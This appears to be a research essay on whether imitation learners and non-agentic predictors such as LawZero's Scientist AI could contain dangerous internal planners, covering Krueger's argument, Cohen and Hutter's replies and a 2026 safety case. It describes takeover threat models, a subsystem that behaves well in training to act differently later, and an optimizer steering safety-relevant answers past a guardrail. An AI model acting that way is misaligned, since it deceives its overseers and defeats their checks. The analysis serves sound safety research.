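David Krueger raised a related worry in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. A flexible model with a reasonable preference for simplicity that learns to imitate human decisions should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. But the approximation won't be exact. For instance, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. That planner could adopt dangerous intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because they help with almost any final goal.

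In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, Krueger says the core of the argument is that a simplicity prior tends to favour something like a planning process over something like a lookup table. Leaving out a limit on planning can shorten the description further, because "looks 12 moves ahead" needs a number and "takes a shortest route" doesn't.

If stating the limit takes 20 bits and improves each prediction by 0.37 bits, the limited planner needs fewer bits in total after about 55 observations, so a learner with plenty of varied data should include the limit. But if every recorded trip is shorter than 12 moves, the limit never changes a prediction, and including it adds 20 bits with no benefit. A network might also learn to plan before it learns the limits of people's planning, and so plan better than they do for part of its training.

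Krueger lists several counter-arguments, including that small mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and that designers could choose a type of model that rules out planning. One commenter adds that a second network could learn to tell imitations from real behaviour, and that it wouldn't need to be very capable to detect an imitator seizing control of a laboratory. Krueger doubts that anyone will have a good enough detector in time for the first systems that need it, but is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

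### Cohen and Hutter's replies

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments, including Krueger's, that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "accomplish X (optimally)" is often a simpler concept than accomplishing X as a human would. The wording is theirs, but it fits Krueger's example of a planner without limits.

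They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. A model in which people plan like humans in most situations but perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. If a slightly different model fits better, an advanced learner will probably find it. This argument is convincing when the data show how human planning differs from perfect planning, but it doesn't help when every recorded trip is too short to reveal that difference.

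Their general argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would be imitating humans extremely poorly. One objection is that nobody has ever had the means to take control, so the data can't show what people would do if they had them. For the same reason, the lack of takeovers is only weak evidence that people plan imperfectly, since a perfect planner with one person's money and knowledge might also fail. Everyday mistakes, such as chess blunders and missed trains, are better evidence because a model of perfect planning predicts them badly.

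Cohen and Hutter also answer what they call the Rational Subroutine Argument, which they trace to a January 2023 tweet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tweet contains only the first half of the argument, that anything able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain that ability. Their version adds a second step, in which this ability discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then controls them.

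They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator works out how a person would get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. This produces only values in memory, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails. A plan would take effect on its own only if the routine's available actions were writing values to those same places in memory. Such a plan wouldn't help the imitator, because the people it imitates don't choose among those actions.

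This reply works well for a system that only reports probabilities, but less well for an imitator that acts in a person's place. A program carries out each action the imitator predicts and then prompts it for the next one, so the combined system does send the emails. Its safety then depends on whether the imitator has learned the person's goals and limits correctly.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that predicting people calls for human planning, which is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and ask why simulating optimal planning would help. The optimal planning they have in mind would use every resource in reach, and nothing suggests that predicting people requires that. But planning well beyond human ability can help predict people in a narrow field, as Stockfish's scores did in Carlson's study of elite chess players.

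The replies cover only imitation, but developers of leading language models also train them to earn rewards. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for behaving too differently from the original predictive model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the original is a Bayesian model of a trusted person's behaviour.

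### A planner that directs the predictor's own computation

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about next, and that the part of a predictor that makes those choices has its own goal of predicting accurately. This part is a planner, but it doesn't represent any person. As Cohen and Hutter summarize the worry, it would try to gain control over humanity and use every available resource to predict better.

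They reply that this part of the predictor could model its own choices in two ways. In the simpler model, a choice affects only the current computation, which ends with the prediction. In the larger one, it also affects the Earth through the computer that runs the predictor. Both fit the evidence, because no earlier choice has had a visible effect outside the computation. But the larger model must also specify how the Earth would differ if that computer had done something else. This makes it longer without improving any prediction, so a learner should prefer the simpler one.

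The reply no longer holds if a predictor can search the web or run programs before answering, because its choices then affect things outside the computation and it sees the results. In their 2026 safety-case paper, Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool only if it reduces error on the current question, and they would never train the predictor to steer the world through its tool calls.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another possibility, in which part of the system has its own goal and behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in an imitator, this part would only approve whatever the human-predicting part produces during training. A constant "yes" would do the same, so training should put the part's weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter expect the same pressure if the two parts share weights. They compare this to a network that learns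 to recognise both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gradually loses its ability to recognise music.

A reused planner is a harder case. The second goal and the rule for switching to it could fade during training, but the ability to plan would remain because the model keeps using it to predict people.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers gave one class twice the weight of another.

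They argue that a system needs all three to pose the risks they describe. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals and only estimate probabilities. By this definition, the predictor can contain a planner for the courier without being an agent, because it has no preference about where the courier goes.

Part of the method in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is to avoid learning human goals by imitation. The paper explains that people write for a purpose, so a system that learns to continue text also learns how people pursue their goals. Even so, the paper doesn't consider a pure text predictor goal-directed until someone gives it a goal, for example through further training or a program that acts on its outputs. The Scientist AI system would learn from records of who said what. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth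 is flat, the system would learn more about the people making the claims, but would not necessarily assign them a higher probability of being true.

The 2025 proposal also considers how agency could emerge unintentionally. Suppose the town opens whichever gate the forecast names, and the courier always uses the open one. "North" and "east" would both be correct forecasts, so a hidden preference could determine which one the predictor gives without making it less accurate. One remedy is to ask the predictor what the courier would do if nobody saw the forecast. The 2026 design can instead estimate what would follow from each possible forecast and leave any choice between them to separate rules that people can inspect.

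A system that tried to maximise its long-term accuracy could have an incentive to make the world more predictable. The Scientist AI would therefore train on fixed data, with no feedback about the effects of its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan across several questions.

### The 2026 safety case

LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, published a formal safety case in July 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail withholds any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of a particular harm by more than a set amount.

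They then group all possible predictors by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C a limit on how many times larger training can make the share in any group. At every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

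They illustrate this with a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that harming 100 users would require the predictor to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and with an internal planner they might not be, because a single misdirected goal could lead to all 10,000. A probability of one in 10^20,000 corresponds to a description length of about 66,000 bits, while the second goal in the courier example needed only about 50. This suggests that R depends more on how easily one mechanism can coordinate the errors than on how many errors the harm requires. That is again an inference, and a network's random starting weights need not follow a prior based only on description length.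 The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors follow directions in which the loss hardly changes.

Bengio and colleagues' safety case doesn't rule out internal optimizers. They concede that one could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but argue that such an optimizer would still need a rare pattern of errors, which training would penalise. Researchers could test this by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

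### Whether the people in the model count

A good predictor of people needs models of agents, including dishonest ones. According to the 2026 paper, an ideal predictor "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one", because it has no objective for its own answers. If the evidence pointed to a hidden schemer, the predictor would assign a high probability to the harm that person might cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious. By this standard, containing a model of a courier doesn't make the predictor an agent, however well that model plans, as long as its plans are used only to predict the courier.

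That can change when someone acts on the predictions. A user could ask what an expert with a certain goal would do, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The predictor would be the same, but the modelled expert's goal would direct real actions.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest not letting the public ask any questions about how agents behave. Their example is asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD, but the rule would also forbid asking where the courier will go next. Restricting public questions doesn't remove the need to model agents, though. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a non-agentic predictor could soon improve the monitoring of untrusted AI agents, and such a monitor has to predict what the agents' plans will lead to.
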